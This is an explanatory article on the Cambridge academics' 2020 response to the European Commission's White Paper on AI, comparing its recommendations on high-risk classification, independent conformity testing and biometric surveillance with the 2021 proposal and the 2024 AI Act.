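# The Cambridge response to the EU's 2020 White Paper on AI

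## The White Paper, the consultation and the six authors

The Cambridge response to the EU's 2020 White Paper on AI is a set of comments that six academics, four of them at the University of Cambridge, sent to the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, in June 2020. The Commission had asked the public how it should regulate artificial intelligence. In *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) replied that the Commission should keep its plan for independent centres to test high-risk AI before sale, and "not water it down". The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 kept compulsory checks before sale, but let the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, do the checks themselves.

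### A plan open to comment

A White Paper is a non-binding document in which the Commission sets out how the EU might act in some field and asks for reactions before it drafts a law. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 19 February 2020, aimed to promote the uptake of AI through an "ecosystem of excellence", for which it planned research centres, training and enough incentives to attract more than €20 billion of investment a year. It also aimed to deal with the risks of some uses of AI through an "ecosystem of trust", for which it outlined a set of legal rules. It did not cover military AI. The Cambridge authors wrote almost entirely about the rules.

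The Commission first argued that a new law was needed because existing laws had gaps. General EU safety legislation covered products but not services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own. It dealt mainly with dangers present when a product went on sale, but software updates or continued learning can change an AI system afterwards. The rules did not make clear who was responsible if a second firm added AI to a finished product. Many AI systems are so opaque that a victim of discrimination, for example, would struggle to prove that anyone had broken the law. Several member states were also considering their own rules, which the Commission feared would split the single market.

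Its answer was to regulate by risk. Only "high-risk" applications, which in most cases meant a risky use in a risky sector, would face new mandatory requirements. Everything else would stay under existing law, with a voluntary label for firms that wanted one. The requirements came under six heads:

- training data
- record-keeping
- information for users and authorities
- robustness and accuracy
- human oversight
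- special rules for certain uses, such as remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces)

A supplier would have to show that a high-risk system met these requirements before putting it on the market. EU lawyers call this procedure a conformity assessment, and makers of machinery, toys and medical devices already go through one. The Cambridge authors most wanted to protect the plan's role for independent testing centres in carrying out these assessments.

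The wording was tentative throughout. The Commission described the scope of the rules as a "working assumption" and wrote that the requirements "could consist of" the items above. It did not have to include any of them in a draft law, so there was reason to ask it to keep the plan.

### The consultation

Anyone could respond to the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) from 19 February to 14 June 2020 by filling in an online questionnaire. It covered support for AI in the economy and public administration, options for regulation, and safety and liability, according to the consultation's results page. Most questions offered fixed answers, some with a box for comments, and respondents could also upload a position paper. The Cambridge text follows the questionnaire closely. It reproduces the questions on regulation and the authors' answers, followed by long arguments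 for those answers. The authors rated every proposed requirement "very important". CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the text, put it online on 15 June, the day after the consultation closed.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which introduces the 2021 proposal, gives the fullest count of responses. Of 1,215 contributions, 406 came from individuals, 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from civil society, 152 from academic and research institutions, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others. Individuals and businesses made up more than three-fifths of the total, and academic and research institutions about an eighth. Respondents also sent more than 450 position papers, over 400 alongside a questionnaire and over 50 on their own. Respondents chose to take part, so the Commission's percentages describe their views and not European opinion at large.

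The Commission paid consultants to do part of the reading. For their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) screened 408 position papers and analysed 6,667 free-text answers to 18 questions. They sorted the arguments by type of respondent under headings such as the definition of AI, the costs of regulation and the requirements for high-risk systems.

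### Six academics, writing for themselves

The submission came from two Cambridge centres. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies dangers that could end or cripple human civilisation, including those from new technologies. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) works on the ethics and social effects of AI.

Haydn Belfield, the first-named author, was a research associate and academic project manager at CSER. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, studies how to measure the abilities of machines. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who trained in genomics, helped to lead CSER and worked with CFI. Matthijs Maas was completing a doctorate in law at the University of Copenhagen. Alexa Hagerty, an anthropologist at Cambridge, was studying the social effects of AI, and Jess Whittlestone had moved from behavioural science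 to AI policy at CFI. Their backgrounds in engineering, law and social science help to explain why the text covers subjects ranging from the reproducibility of test results to the low-paid human labour behind some products sold as AI.

The byline under the web page's title names five authors and omits Hagerty, while the line introducing the submission names all six. The executive summary opens with "We are a group of academic researchers on AI" and places the group at three universities (València, Copenhagen and Cambridge) and at CFI. It does not mention CSER, even though CSER published the text and Belfield worked there.

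CSER introduced the document as the response that "our researchers submitted", which acknowledges the researchers as its own without adopting their views. Avin and Belfield's earlier *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* shows how a submission in the centre's name would have looked. It opens with "We are writing from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk". The 2020 submission has no such wording for either centre. It is best read as the opinion of six academics who gave their affiliations to identify themselves to officials.

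That earlier text was also part of a longer history of contact with the Commission. In June 2018 the Commission had set up an expert group, which eventually had 52 members, to write ethics guidelines for AI. The group invited comments on its draft between December 2018 and February 2019, and Belfield and Shahar Avin, a colleague at CSER, sent theirs. They praised the draft for treating robustness and safety as separate requirements, and compared AI to a bridge, which nobody would trust unless it was both sturdy and safe to cross. They also proposed methods that the draft had not listed, including red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, security features built into AI chips, protection for whistleblowers and, in some circumstances, the monitoring of inputs to AI such as hardware and data.

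The 2020 submission repeats several of these ideas. It again recommends red-teaming and secure hardware, and it again uses the bridge comparison, this time to argue that a self-driving car should not face looser rules than the bridge it drives over. The Commission also took the expert group's finished guidelines into account when it listed the White Paper's requirements, so Belfield had commented on a draft of one of the White Paper's sources before he commented on the White Paper itself. This is some evidence of access but weak evidence of influence, because robustness and safety were in the expert group's draft before he and Avin praised them, and the group had more than 500 other comments to consider.

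Five of the six authors wrote to the Commission again in August 2021, this time about the draft Act. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) recall "many useful discussions with the Commission". They name only one occasion, a presentation at the 2020 assembly of the AI Alliance, a forum of about 4,000 participants that the Commission had launched two years before. They list these contacts to introduce themselves, and do not claim that the contacts changed the draft. The news service Science|Business also interviewed Belfield about the coming rules. In the extract that CSER published, he spoke of an opportunity to tackle high-risk uses of AI and to set standards for the world, but claimed no achievements for himself or his colleagues.

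### What it would take to show influence

A resemblance between a consultation response and a later law is weak evidence that the response influenced the law. The evidence is stronger if the idea was not already in the document under consultation and few other respondents asked for the same thing. It also helps to have a record linking the law to the response, such as a footnote, a drafting note or an official's recollection.

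The submission's main request does not meet the first of these conditions, because outside testing was the Commission's own idea. Much of the rest of the submission also repeats the Commission's ideas. Seven of the 28 recommendations in the executive summary begin with "Keep", and following them would only have meant carrying out the Commission's existing plan. Such support may still matter if officials are wavering and need allies, but it does not change the wording of a law.

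The authors' additions make better test cases. They asked, for example, that developers record the computational resources used to build a system, and that the rules bind suppliers of AI components that many other firms build into their products. Neither point is among the White Paper's listed requirements. The authors acknowledged that some of their other additions were not original. They took the idea of several tiers of risk from the German Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the German government. Renda and colleagues described the same scheme to the European Commission in their study.

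Many other respondents shared the Cambridge authors' broad views. According to the European Commission, a large majority thought that the law had gaps or that new legislation was needed, and most explicitly favoured a risk-based approach. Because hundreds of people held this position, it can't be credited to any single response. The authors' support for outside testing was less widely shared, since more than half of those who gave a view on enforcement preferred to let companies assess their own risks in advance. If the Commission had sided with the authors on testing, against this larger group, the case that they influenced it would be stronger.

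The Commission's documents count and group opinions, so they offer little written trace of any single response. The memorandum's summary of the consultation sorts respondents by type and names none of them. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the staff paper that weighed the options for a law, opens by citing "the results of the public consultation" as one body of support. The Commission also put the individual responses online, so anyone can check whether distinctive phrases from a position paper appear in the draft. Even a match would need careful interpretation, because two authors can borrow from the same third source, as the German tiers show.

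### Studies of the whole consultation

In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, David Lake (2026) examines which kinds of argument in the position papers from the 2020 consultation resemble the Act that the EU adopted in 2024. Lake started with 440 papers and dropped 114 that were too short or not in English. A program then searched the sentences of the remaining 326 for a fixed list of words and phrases, such as "fundamental rights", "certification" and "prosperity", and assigned each match to a theme. This gave every paper a profile of the themes it stressed, and a clustering algorithm sorted the profiles into six groups. Lake ran the White Paper and the Act through the same program and measured how closely each group's profile resembled that of each document.

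The groups only partly matched types of organisation. Companies and business associations made up about 70% of one group and NGOs were the largest part of another, but the biggest group, which Lake calls technical governance, mixed firms, universities, NGOs and public authorities who wrote about standards, certification and oversight. Between the White Paper and the Act, the emphasis on regulatory mechanisms grew more than any other theme, while discussion of innovation and growth shrank. Resemblance to the official text fell least for the technical-governance group over those four years and most for the innovation and industry groups, with rights-oriented papers in between. Lake attributes this to the drafting of the law, in which demands that officials can write as duties or procedures survive and broad aspirations tend not to.

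The Cambridge submission focuses so heavily on conformity assessments that it would probably belong to the technical-governance group, though Lake reports results by group and does not place it. Lake makes no causal claim and did not study the drafting or the negotiations, so the results are not evidence that the submission influenced the outcome. The method also records a sentence's topic but not its position. In one of the thesis's own examples, CompTIA, a technology trade association, complains that the plan would create a backlog at the new testing centres. The program coded the complaint under technical infrastructure because it contains the word "testing", and it would have coded a request for more testing centres the same way.

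Part of the shift towards regulatory language must also come from the genre, as Lake accepts, since any regulation devotes more text to duties and authorities than a policy paper does. Lake argues that the pattern was already visible in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but measures only the White Paper and the final Act in the thesis, so this remains an assertion. The filtering account is plausible, but the evidence for it would look much the same if the Commission had read no position papers.

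Lake draws on two peer-reviewed articles on related topics. Krarup and Horst, in *Big Data & Society* in 2023, treat European AI policy as a way of building a digital single market, and Lake uses their work to discuss the conflict between competitiveness and protection. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, in *Business and Politics* in 2024, examine what businesses and other non-state actors wanted from EU regulation of AI. Lake cites them for the finding that shared beliefs count for more than money in EU lobbying, although, judging by its title, the article studies what these groups preferred rather than whether they got it. To fill that gap, Lake recommends interviewing Commission officials and the parliamentary teams that handled the Act.

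## Deciding which uses of AI count as high-risk

The White Paper reserved its compulsory requirements for high-risk AI, so the definition of "high-risk" would determine how far the future law reached. The European Commission proposed two criteria, and an application had to meet both. It had to belong to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the law would list those sectors in full. The particular use also had to be risky. The Commission gave the example that healthcare might well be a listed sector, but a fault in a hospital's appointment scheduling system would not normally do enough harm to justify new rules. To judge a use, officials could ask whether it might cause death, injury or "significant material or immaterial damage", whether it had legal or similarly important effects on someone's rights, and whether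 people could reasonably avoid those effects.

Some risky uses of AI occur in every sector, so the Commission supplemented its list of high-risk sectors with "exceptional instances", which would count as high-risk wherever they occurred. Its examples were AI for recruitment, AI in situations affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification along with "other intrusive surveillance technologies". Biometric identification counted as remote only if a system continually checked many people in a public place against a database, so a passport gate that compares one traveller with one photograph did not qualify.

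### What the authors defended

Belfield and colleagues supported the two criteria and the exceptional instances. They favoured limiting the requirements to high-risk uses partly because the EU could make sure that the requirements and assessments worked well there before deciding how far to extend them. They also wanted the law to settle what was high-risk, because they thought that letting developers judge their own products case by case would create uncertainty for everyone. SHERPA, a research project that also answered the consultation, however, expressed concern about the proposed framework for assessing high-risk applications.

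The Cambridge response asked the Commission to keep the phrase "significant immaterial damage", under which it included discrimination, loss of privacy, defamation, limits on free expression and serious economic loss. Many of these harms would have met the test anyway, since effects on a person's rights were a separate ground. The phrase mattered most for harms such as a ruined reputation. Concern about immaterial harm was common in the consultation, where 89% of respondents called discriminatory outcomes from AI an important or very important concern.

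The Cambridge response welcomed the breadth of the surveillance clause, which would cover systems that recognise people by their walk or by a laser reading of their heartbeat. It also described the exceptional instances as clear enough for companies to know whether a product was covered. That is doubtful for surveillance, because the Commission did not define "other intrusive surveillance technologies", and a clause broad enough to cover future inventions makes it hard for a firm to tell whether its product is included.

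The most careful argument in the Cambridge response is that a company's own safeguards should not affect whether its system is classified as high-risk. Safeguards such as strict internal controls or staff review of every output belong in the conformity assessment. If they could also lower the classification, a company could avoid the assessment by claiming to have the safeguards that the assessor was supposed to check. For example, if a program that ranks patients by urgency escaped the high-risk class because its maker promised that a nurse checks each ranking, nobody outside the company would find out whether the nurse had time to do it.

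But human involvement is sometimes part of the use itself. In the White Paper, the Commission distinguished between AI that gives specialised information to doctors, AI that informs patients directly and AI that performs medical tasks on a patient, and noted that each raises different safety questions. The rule proposed in the Cambridge response works best if regulators classify a system by the task it performs and ignore promises about how carefully people will supervise it.

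### A list of uses in place of the sector test

The sector test did not survive into the 2021 proposal. Under the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), a system could be high-risk in two ways. It could be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needed a third-party conformity assessment under EU product laws. Or it could appear in Annex III, a list of specific uses under eight headings:

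- biometric identification and categorisation of people
- critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential public and private services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

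Each heading covered only the uses listed under it. The employment entry, for example, covered tools for advertising vacancies, screening applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks and monitoring performance. Recruitment and remote biometric identification, which had been exceptions in the White Paper, were now ordinary entries. In effect, the Commission had made listing specific uses the general rule, where the White Paper had done so only for exceptions. Firms could look up a use without arguing about sectors, but a harmful unlisted use would escape the requirements until someone added it.

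The new structure covered only some of the high-risk uses that the Cambridge response had given as examples. The response had suggested the management of electricity grids, and Annex III included safety components in electricity supply. "Black-box" medicine would count as high-risk through the medical device laws if the device needed outside assessment. The Commission left self-driving cars to separate vehicle legislation, which it would have to adapt later. Pandemic modelling was not on the list.

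Belfield and colleagues also wanted to add policing to the White Paper's account of the public sector, which covered asylum, migration, border control, the courts, social security and employment services. They gave predictive policing and bomb disposal robots as examples. Annex III listed seven police uses, including predicting who will offend, lie detection and judging the reliability of evidence. It did not include bomb disposal robots, which fits the European Commission's explanation that the stand-alone systems on the list mainly affected fundamental rights.

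The 2021 proposal matched the Cambridge response's position on safeguards. It classified systems by their intended purpose, and a provider could not move a listed use out of the high-risk class by promising good supervision.

The law's reach also depended on what counted as AI. At least 11% of large companies and 10% of small and medium-sized ones told the Commission that the White Paper's definition was too broad, while civil society organisations tended to find it too narrow. The Commission responded in 2021 with a general definition tied to a list of techniques, including machine learning and older logic-based and statistical methods.

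### More tiers

The White Paper set a single threshold for high risk, so a system just above it would face all the requirements and one just below it would face none. Belfield and colleagues asked the Commission to consider several tiers, so that the rules could fit the risk more closely. They cited the German Data Ethics Commission's scheme and the EU's law on medical devices, which already used several risk levels.

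The Commission's White Paper described the German scheme as a five-level system, running from no regulation for the most innocuous AI to a complete ban on the most dangerous. Renda and colleagues add that the scheme ranked systems by their potential for harm, regardless of sector, and that the ban at the fifth level could be full or partial.

The 2021 proposal had three classes: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk. In the top class the Commission proposed to ban four practices:

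- subliminal manipulation likely to cause physical or psychological harm
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people, with the same result
- certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities
- live biometric identification by police in public, with exceptions

Belfield and colleagues had not asked for the first three bans, although the German scheme they recommended included a banned tier. Most systems in the bottom class faced no new duties, but some had to meet transparency rules. A chatbot's provider, for instance, had to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine.

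This gave the law more levels of risk than the White Paper had. Within the high-risk class, though, a program that marks exams faced the same requirements as one that predicts whether a suspect will reoffend. The Cambridge response's argument for more precise rules is strongest here, but the Commission did not adopt it.

### Professional advice and other additions

Belfield and colleagues proposed that AI systems count as another exceptional instance when they take over part of the work of doctors, lawyers or financial advisers, who owe legal duties to the people they advise. They argued that a human responsible for the system should owe the same duties, and that the Commission should specify how the developer and the operator share them.

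The Cambridge response identified a real gap, but the high-risk label would not have closed it. The label brings requirements for data, records and accuracy, among other things. A client whose automated adviser recommends whatever pays its owner best instead needs a duty owed to them and a way to enforce it. The 2021 proposal had no category for AI that replaces professionals. Annex III covered AI that helps judges research and apply the law, and AI that scores people's credit, but not AI that gives the public legal or financial advice.

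The Cambridge response also suggested automated trading, political advertising on social networks, cybersecurity and airborne swarms for future consideration. Annex III listed none of them in 2021. The EU already had specific rules for trading algorithms and drones, so those omissions mattered less. The Commission considered banning the exploitative targeting of voters, but decided to rely on data protection law, consumer law and the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that it had proposed in December 2020.

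### When a small risk reaches millions of people

Some uses of AI may do little harm to any one person and still damage society, for instance by spreading disinformation. Belfield and colleagues wanted the classification to account for such harm and for the number of people affected. For example, they wrote that a social network's recommender system, which chooses the posts each user sees, might not be high-risk with thousands of users but could pose high societal risks with tens of millions. They added that considering scale could help smaller firms.

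Suppose a recommender seriously harms one in 10,000 users each year, and it grows from 5,000 users to 50 million with no change in its code. The expected harm rises from one person every two years to 5,000 people a year. Each user's risk stays the same, but an outside assessment could now prevent far more harm for a similar cost. This is enough to justify examining large systems more closely, even without a theory of societal risk.

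Societal harm can also rise abruptly as the number of users grows. If the recommender changes the votes of 1% of its users, it changes 50 votes with 5,000 users and 500,000 votes with 50 million, and only the larger number is likely to decide a national election. But the number of users is a poor guide to this kind of harm. Fifty votes could decide a local election if all 5,000 users lived in one town, and a weather app with 50 million users may not affect anyone's politics.

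To turn the idea into law, the Commission would have needed to set a threshold number of users, define a user and choose a period over which to count them. It would also have had to choose between counting across the EU and counting by country, since half a million users is a tiny share of the EU's population but roughly the whole population of Malta. It would have needed a measure of harm too. For example, it could have compared how much false content people see through the recommender with how much they would see if posts appeared in chronological order, and decided how large a difference was too large. The Cambridge response offered neither a threshold nor a measure of harm. Its idea also fits awkwardly with assessment before sale, because a new product has no users yet. A rule based on scale would also have to require an assessment when a service grows past the threshold.

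The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, solves the counting problem with one figure. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, reduce the risks they find, and submit to independent audits. These risks include those that their recommenders pose to elections and public debate. The figure falls within the Cambridge response's "tens of millions". It is a sensible threshold because it identifies the companies that must look for harm without having to measure the harm itself. Its weakness is that a platform can dominate a small country and stay well below it.

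Scale had a smaller role in the 2021 proposal. When deciding whether to add a use to Annex III, the Commission would have to consider how widely people used such systems and how many people they could harm. But the number of users did not change any system's class, and social media recommenders were not on the list. The only exemption based on size was for small providers that built credit-scoring systems for their own use.

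The Cambridge response also called for widespread disinformation and manipulation to count as high-risk, and gave deepfakes and AI-generated text as examples. The 2021 proposal required only that deepfakes be disclosed as artificial, a rule that covered images, audio and video but not text. It did class police software for detecting deepfakes as high-risk.

### A pause on remote biometric identification

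Belfield and colleagues called for a moratorium on remote biometric identification, which went further than labelling it high-risk. In the questionnaire, they chose the option that nobody should use it in publicly accessible spaces until the EU had a specific guideline or law. As precedents, they cited the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, an early form of genetic engineering, and the pause on gain-of-function experiments, which can make a pathogen more dangerous. They also noted that Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Axon were reassessing the technology. The precedents show that a pause can give people time to write rules, but they come from laboratory research, where a fairly small community could stop work, whereas public authorities and private companies in Europe were already using face recognition.

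Respondents to the consultation were divided:

| View on remote biometric identification in public spaces | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| No use until there is a specific EU guideline or law (the authors' answer) | 29.2% |
| A general ban | 28% |
| Use only in certain cases and under conditions | 15% |
| Further requirements beyond those for other high-risk AI | 4.5% |
| No further guidelines or rules needed | 6.2% |

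Support for a ban was highest among individual citizens, at 55.4%. Among academic respondents, 39% supported the answer given in the Cambridge response, as did 22.4% of businesses. Another 30.2% of businesses had no opinion.

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission limited police use of live identification in publicly accessible spaces to three purposes: searching for particular victims of crime, including missing children; acting against a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and looking for suspects in offences on an EU list that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. Police could use it only if national law authorised it, and a judge or an independent authority had to approve each use in advance, except in urgent cases.

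The moratorium would have gone further than the 2021 proposal, since it covered private companies and searches of recorded footage as well as live use by police. The proposal classed those other uses as high-risk but allowed them if they met its requirements and complied with data protection law. The two positions do not conflict, because the Cambridge response asked for a pause until the EU legislated, and the 2021 proposal was a draft of that legislation. The response did not specify which uses the law should eventually permit.

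### Labels and codes of conduct

The White Paper suggested a voluntary quality label for AI outside the high-risk class. A firm could choose to meet the high-risk requirements, or a similar set, and use the label to advertise this. Once it used the label, the requirements would be binding. Belfield and colleagues strongly supported the idea, provided that any firm that chose to apply had to pass a conformity assessment to earn the label. Otherwise buyers would be relying on the firm's own word.

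The Commission later studied a voluntary label as an alternative to compulsory rules. Providers would have assessed themselves, and public authorities would have checked on them afterwards. The Commission instead chose compulsory rules for high-risk AI and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Providers could write the codes themselves and include promises on subjects such as environmental sustainability and the diversity of their development teams. The codes kept the voluntary element of the Cambridge plan but dropped the assessment, which would have given buyers a reason to trust the label.

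### What the adopted Act changed

The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), kept the Annex III list but added an exemption, which the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) call a "filter". A provider can judge that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task, but must still register it. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. It depends on the system's task, which is a better basis than a firm's safeguards, but it gives developers the case-by-case judgement that Belfield and colleagues had opposed.

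The Act also bans more practices than the 2021 proposal did. The *Relazione feedback consultazione Commissione UE su pratiche vietate* (2025), a report on a later consultation about the prohibited practices, covers four additions: predicting crime by individuals, untargeted scraping of facial images, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Before publishing the 2021 proposal, the Commission had considered banning predictive policing but decided that the high-risk requirements would be enough. Annex III now also includes AI intended to influence elections or how people vote, which partly meets the Cambridge response's request on political advertising.

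## Independent testing before a system is sold

Someone has to check that a high-risk system meets the requirements, and EU product law has two ways of doing this before sale. Under internal control, the provider examines its own system, records the results and signs a declaration that the system complies. Under third-party assessment, a notified body (a testing or certification organisation designated by a member state) examines the system or its documentation and can refuse a certificate. Both are ex ante checks. In ex post enforcement, public authorities inspect systems already on sale, follow up complaints, fine firms and order products off the market.

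Internal control is quick and cheap, but the firm checking its own product wants it to pass. Outside assessment removes that conflict of interest but adds fees and delay, and it requires competent assessors. Ex post enforcement can show how a system behaves in real use, though by then the system may have harmed people. It also works poorly when victims can't see the harm. For example, if a program ranks a job applicant too low, the applicant will rarely find out and so will rarely complain.

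### A plan already in the White Paper

The White Paper outlined a conformity assessment that could include testing, inspection or certification, and checks of the algorithms and the data used in development. For products that already went through an EU assessment, the AI checks would become part of that assessment. Other systems might need a new procedure. Notified bodies could carry out the assessments, and testing centres "should enable the independent audit and assessment of AI-systems". The European Commission's investment plans also included proposed funding for "world reference testing centres".

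Belfield and colleagues were defending an existing plan when they asked for external assessment. They argued against the obvious alternative, self-assessment, and asked for stricter rules on old systems and pilots.

### Small firms and expertise

The Cambridge response also argued that independent testing would be fairer to small and medium-sized firms, which would struggle more than large companies to build their own assessment systems. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made the same point in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for digital technology companies, argued instead that smaller firms might be unable to afford expensive and repeated conformity assessments.

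DIGITALEUROPE has the stronger argument in this exchange unless someone subsidises the testing. A small firm that uses an outside assessor has to pay a fee and still do the internal work, because the assessor needs documents and test results to examine. The 2021 proposal eased this burden with a rule that conformity assessment fees should take account of small providers' interests and be reduced in proportion to their size and market size.

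Belfield and colleagues instead wanted the centres to advise firms before, during and after the assessment, so that the process would help firms improve their systems as well as pass or fail them. This advice would help a firm with no specialist staff. But a centre that has told a firm how to fix its system has some stake in approving the result, so it would need to keep its advisers separate from its assessors.

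Their argument about expertise is stronger. Developers often know little about the harms their systems could cause, and a dedicated centre can build up knowledge that no single firm has. A centre that has examined 20 recruitment tools will know about common faults that a firm that has built only one may not think to check for. Independent testing would therefore help even firms that are hiding nothing.

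The Cambridge response assumes that the testing centres can find the experts. The Centre for the Governance of AI supported outside assessment but warned that methods for testing AI were far from adequate, especially for safety-critical systems. It asked the Commission to fund research on testing and suggested that the testing centres do some of that research.

### Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon

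Third, Belfield and colleagues argued that self-assessment had already failed. They named Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon as examples and wrote that such companies shouldn't be "marking their own homework" on high-risk AI. They gave no details of the four cases, which involved quite different systems of control.

Volkswagen sold its diesel cars in Europe under type approval. Under this system, a national authority approves a model after an official test that an outside technical service carries out or witnesses. The cars' software detected the test and cut emissions only while it lasted. In the United States, manufacturers ran most of the tests themselves and the regulator checked a sample. Neither system caught the fraud. It began to come to light after the cars had gone on sale, when researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road.

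Boeing's 737 MAX also had an outside regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees while keeping the final decision. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after faulty sensor readings led flight-control software to push the planes' noses down. This case best supports the Cambridge response's argument because Boeing assessed much of its own work within an official procedure.

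Google and Amazon generally needed no outside approval before releasing their AI software. Amazon's best-known failure of this kind, reported by Reuters in 2018, is an experimental recruitment tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon's own staff found the bias and the company abandoned the tool. If the Cambridge response refers to this case, it partly supports internal checks, although no law required Amazon to look for the bias or disclose it.

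The examples therefore show less than the Cambridge response claimed. The Volkswagen case is evidence against predictable outside tests as much as against self-assessment. A testing centre would need to design its own tests, vary them and keep the developer's staff out of the assessment, and systems would still need testing in ordinary use. The Cambridge response also asked for surveillance after sale, which the Volkswagen case supports.

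### Old systems, pilots and updates

Belfield and colleagues opposed a "grandfather clause", an exemption for systems already in use when the law took effect. They argued that a system's deployment date did not affect its risk. An exemption would also give firms a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid improving their systems. But sending every existing high-risk system to new testing centres at once would create a long queue, and Belfield and colleagues proposed no transition period to deal with it.

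Article 83 of the European Commission's 2021 proposal exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the rules began to apply, two years after the law entered into force. These systems would have to comply only if their design or intended purpose later changed significantly. Components of the EU's own large databases for borders, asylum and justice got a further year and a slightly different test. The exemption is one of the clearest differences between the proposal and the Cambridge submission.

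The Cambridge response also recommended that firms run only limited confidential pilots, in coordination with a testing centre, because a system can harm people during a trial. The 2021 proposal offered regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm develops and tests a system for a limited time under a public authority's supervision. If a serious risk appeared, the firm would have to reduce it or suspend the work. However, joining a sandbox was voluntary, and testing centres had no role.

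The two texts were closer on software updates. The White Paper had said that systems that keep learning might need repeated assessments, and the Cambridge response asked for additional checks after sale. Article 43 of the proposal required a provider to repeat the conformity assessment after any substantial modification. Changes that a system made by learning in use didn't count as substantial if the provider had planned and documented them at the first assessment. This exemption is sensible because reassessing a system after every small adjustment would be unworkable. Under internal control, though, the provider would also be the first to judge whether a change was substantial.

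### Who assesses what under Article 43

The European Commission assigned the assessments in Article 43 according to the type of system:

| Type of high-risk system | Assessment before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric identification, where the provider has fully applied official standards or specifications | The provider's choice of internal control or a notified body |
| Biometric identification in all other cases | Notified body |
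| The other seven headings of Annex III, including recruitment, education and policing | Internal control |
| AI in products such as medical devices and machinery | The procedure in the existing product law |

For banks' credit-scoring systems, the assessment would form part of ordinary banking supervision. When police, immigration or asylum authorities were going to use a biometric system that needed outside assessment, a public supervisory authority would assess it instead of a notified body.

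The biometric exception was limited because a provider of face recognition could avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards, once these were available. European standards organisations write these technical documents at the Commission's request, and if a provider follows them, its system is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission expected a large set of them within three or four years, roughly when the new rules would start to apply.

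A product manufacturer with an existing right to skip outside assessment could use it only if it had also applied standards or specifications covering the AI requirements. Certificates from notified bodies would last at most five years before reassessment, but the proposal set no expiry date for a provider's own assessment.

### Why the Commission chose internal control

The Commission considered requiring outside assessment for every high-risk system, or internal control for every one. It rejected the second option because it didn't want to disrupt the outside assessments that many products already went through. For most stand-alone systems, it argued in its memorandum that internal checks could be effective if combined with strong enforcement afterwards. Its reasons were that regulation was at an early stage, the AI sector was very innovative and expertise in auditing was only beginning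 to accumulate. It added that the capacity of notified bodies would have to grow over time.

These are serious practical reasons. If nobody is available to perform a compulsory test, good products stay off the market along with bad ones. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines in its medical device law, partly because there were too few notified bodies to recertify devices in time.

But these are reasons to delay outside assessment, and the shortage of assessors may not end by itself. Few organisations will invest in learning to perform outside assessments if few firms have to buy them. The proposal let the Commission extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III later, after considering how well internal control had worked and whether notified bodies had the capacity. It set no date for that decision. A schedule that began with a few uses, such as police systems and recruitment tools,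 would have given assessors time and a reason to prepare.

Much also depended on the "strong" enforcement that was supposed to compensate for internal control. On paper, authorities had considerable powers. They could obtain the training, validation and testing data and, where necessary, the source code. They could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the data requirements and up to 4% for breaking most others. But the European Commission estimated that supervision could require only one to 25 full-time posts per member state, or at most 675 across the EU's 27 countries. In some small countries, one person would supervise every kind of high-risk AI more or less alone.

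The Commission kept the testing centres in its plans but reduced their role. The publicly funded facilities could give technical support to providers and notified bodies, but they would no longer decide whether most stand-alone systems could go on sale.

### What other respondents wanted

The European Commission gave two accounts of the consultation's answers on enforcement, and they are hard to reconcile. In its July 2020 summary, it reported that 62% of respondents supported a combination of ex ante and ex post checks, 28% external assessment and 21% self-assessment before sale. In its 2021 memorandum, it wrote that more than half of those with an opinion on enforcement favoured "ex-ante risk self-assessment" combined with ex post enforcement. It added that this view was especially common among business associations.

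The three percentages in the summary add up to 111, so some respondents must have chosen more than one answer. Belfield and colleagues chose external assessment, ex post surveillance and the combination. The combination option didn't specify who would do the checking before sale, so a company that wanted to assess itself and an academic who wanted a testing centre could both choose it. If officials counted the combination as support for self-assessment, they would have found a majority for self-assessment that included Belfield and colleagues.

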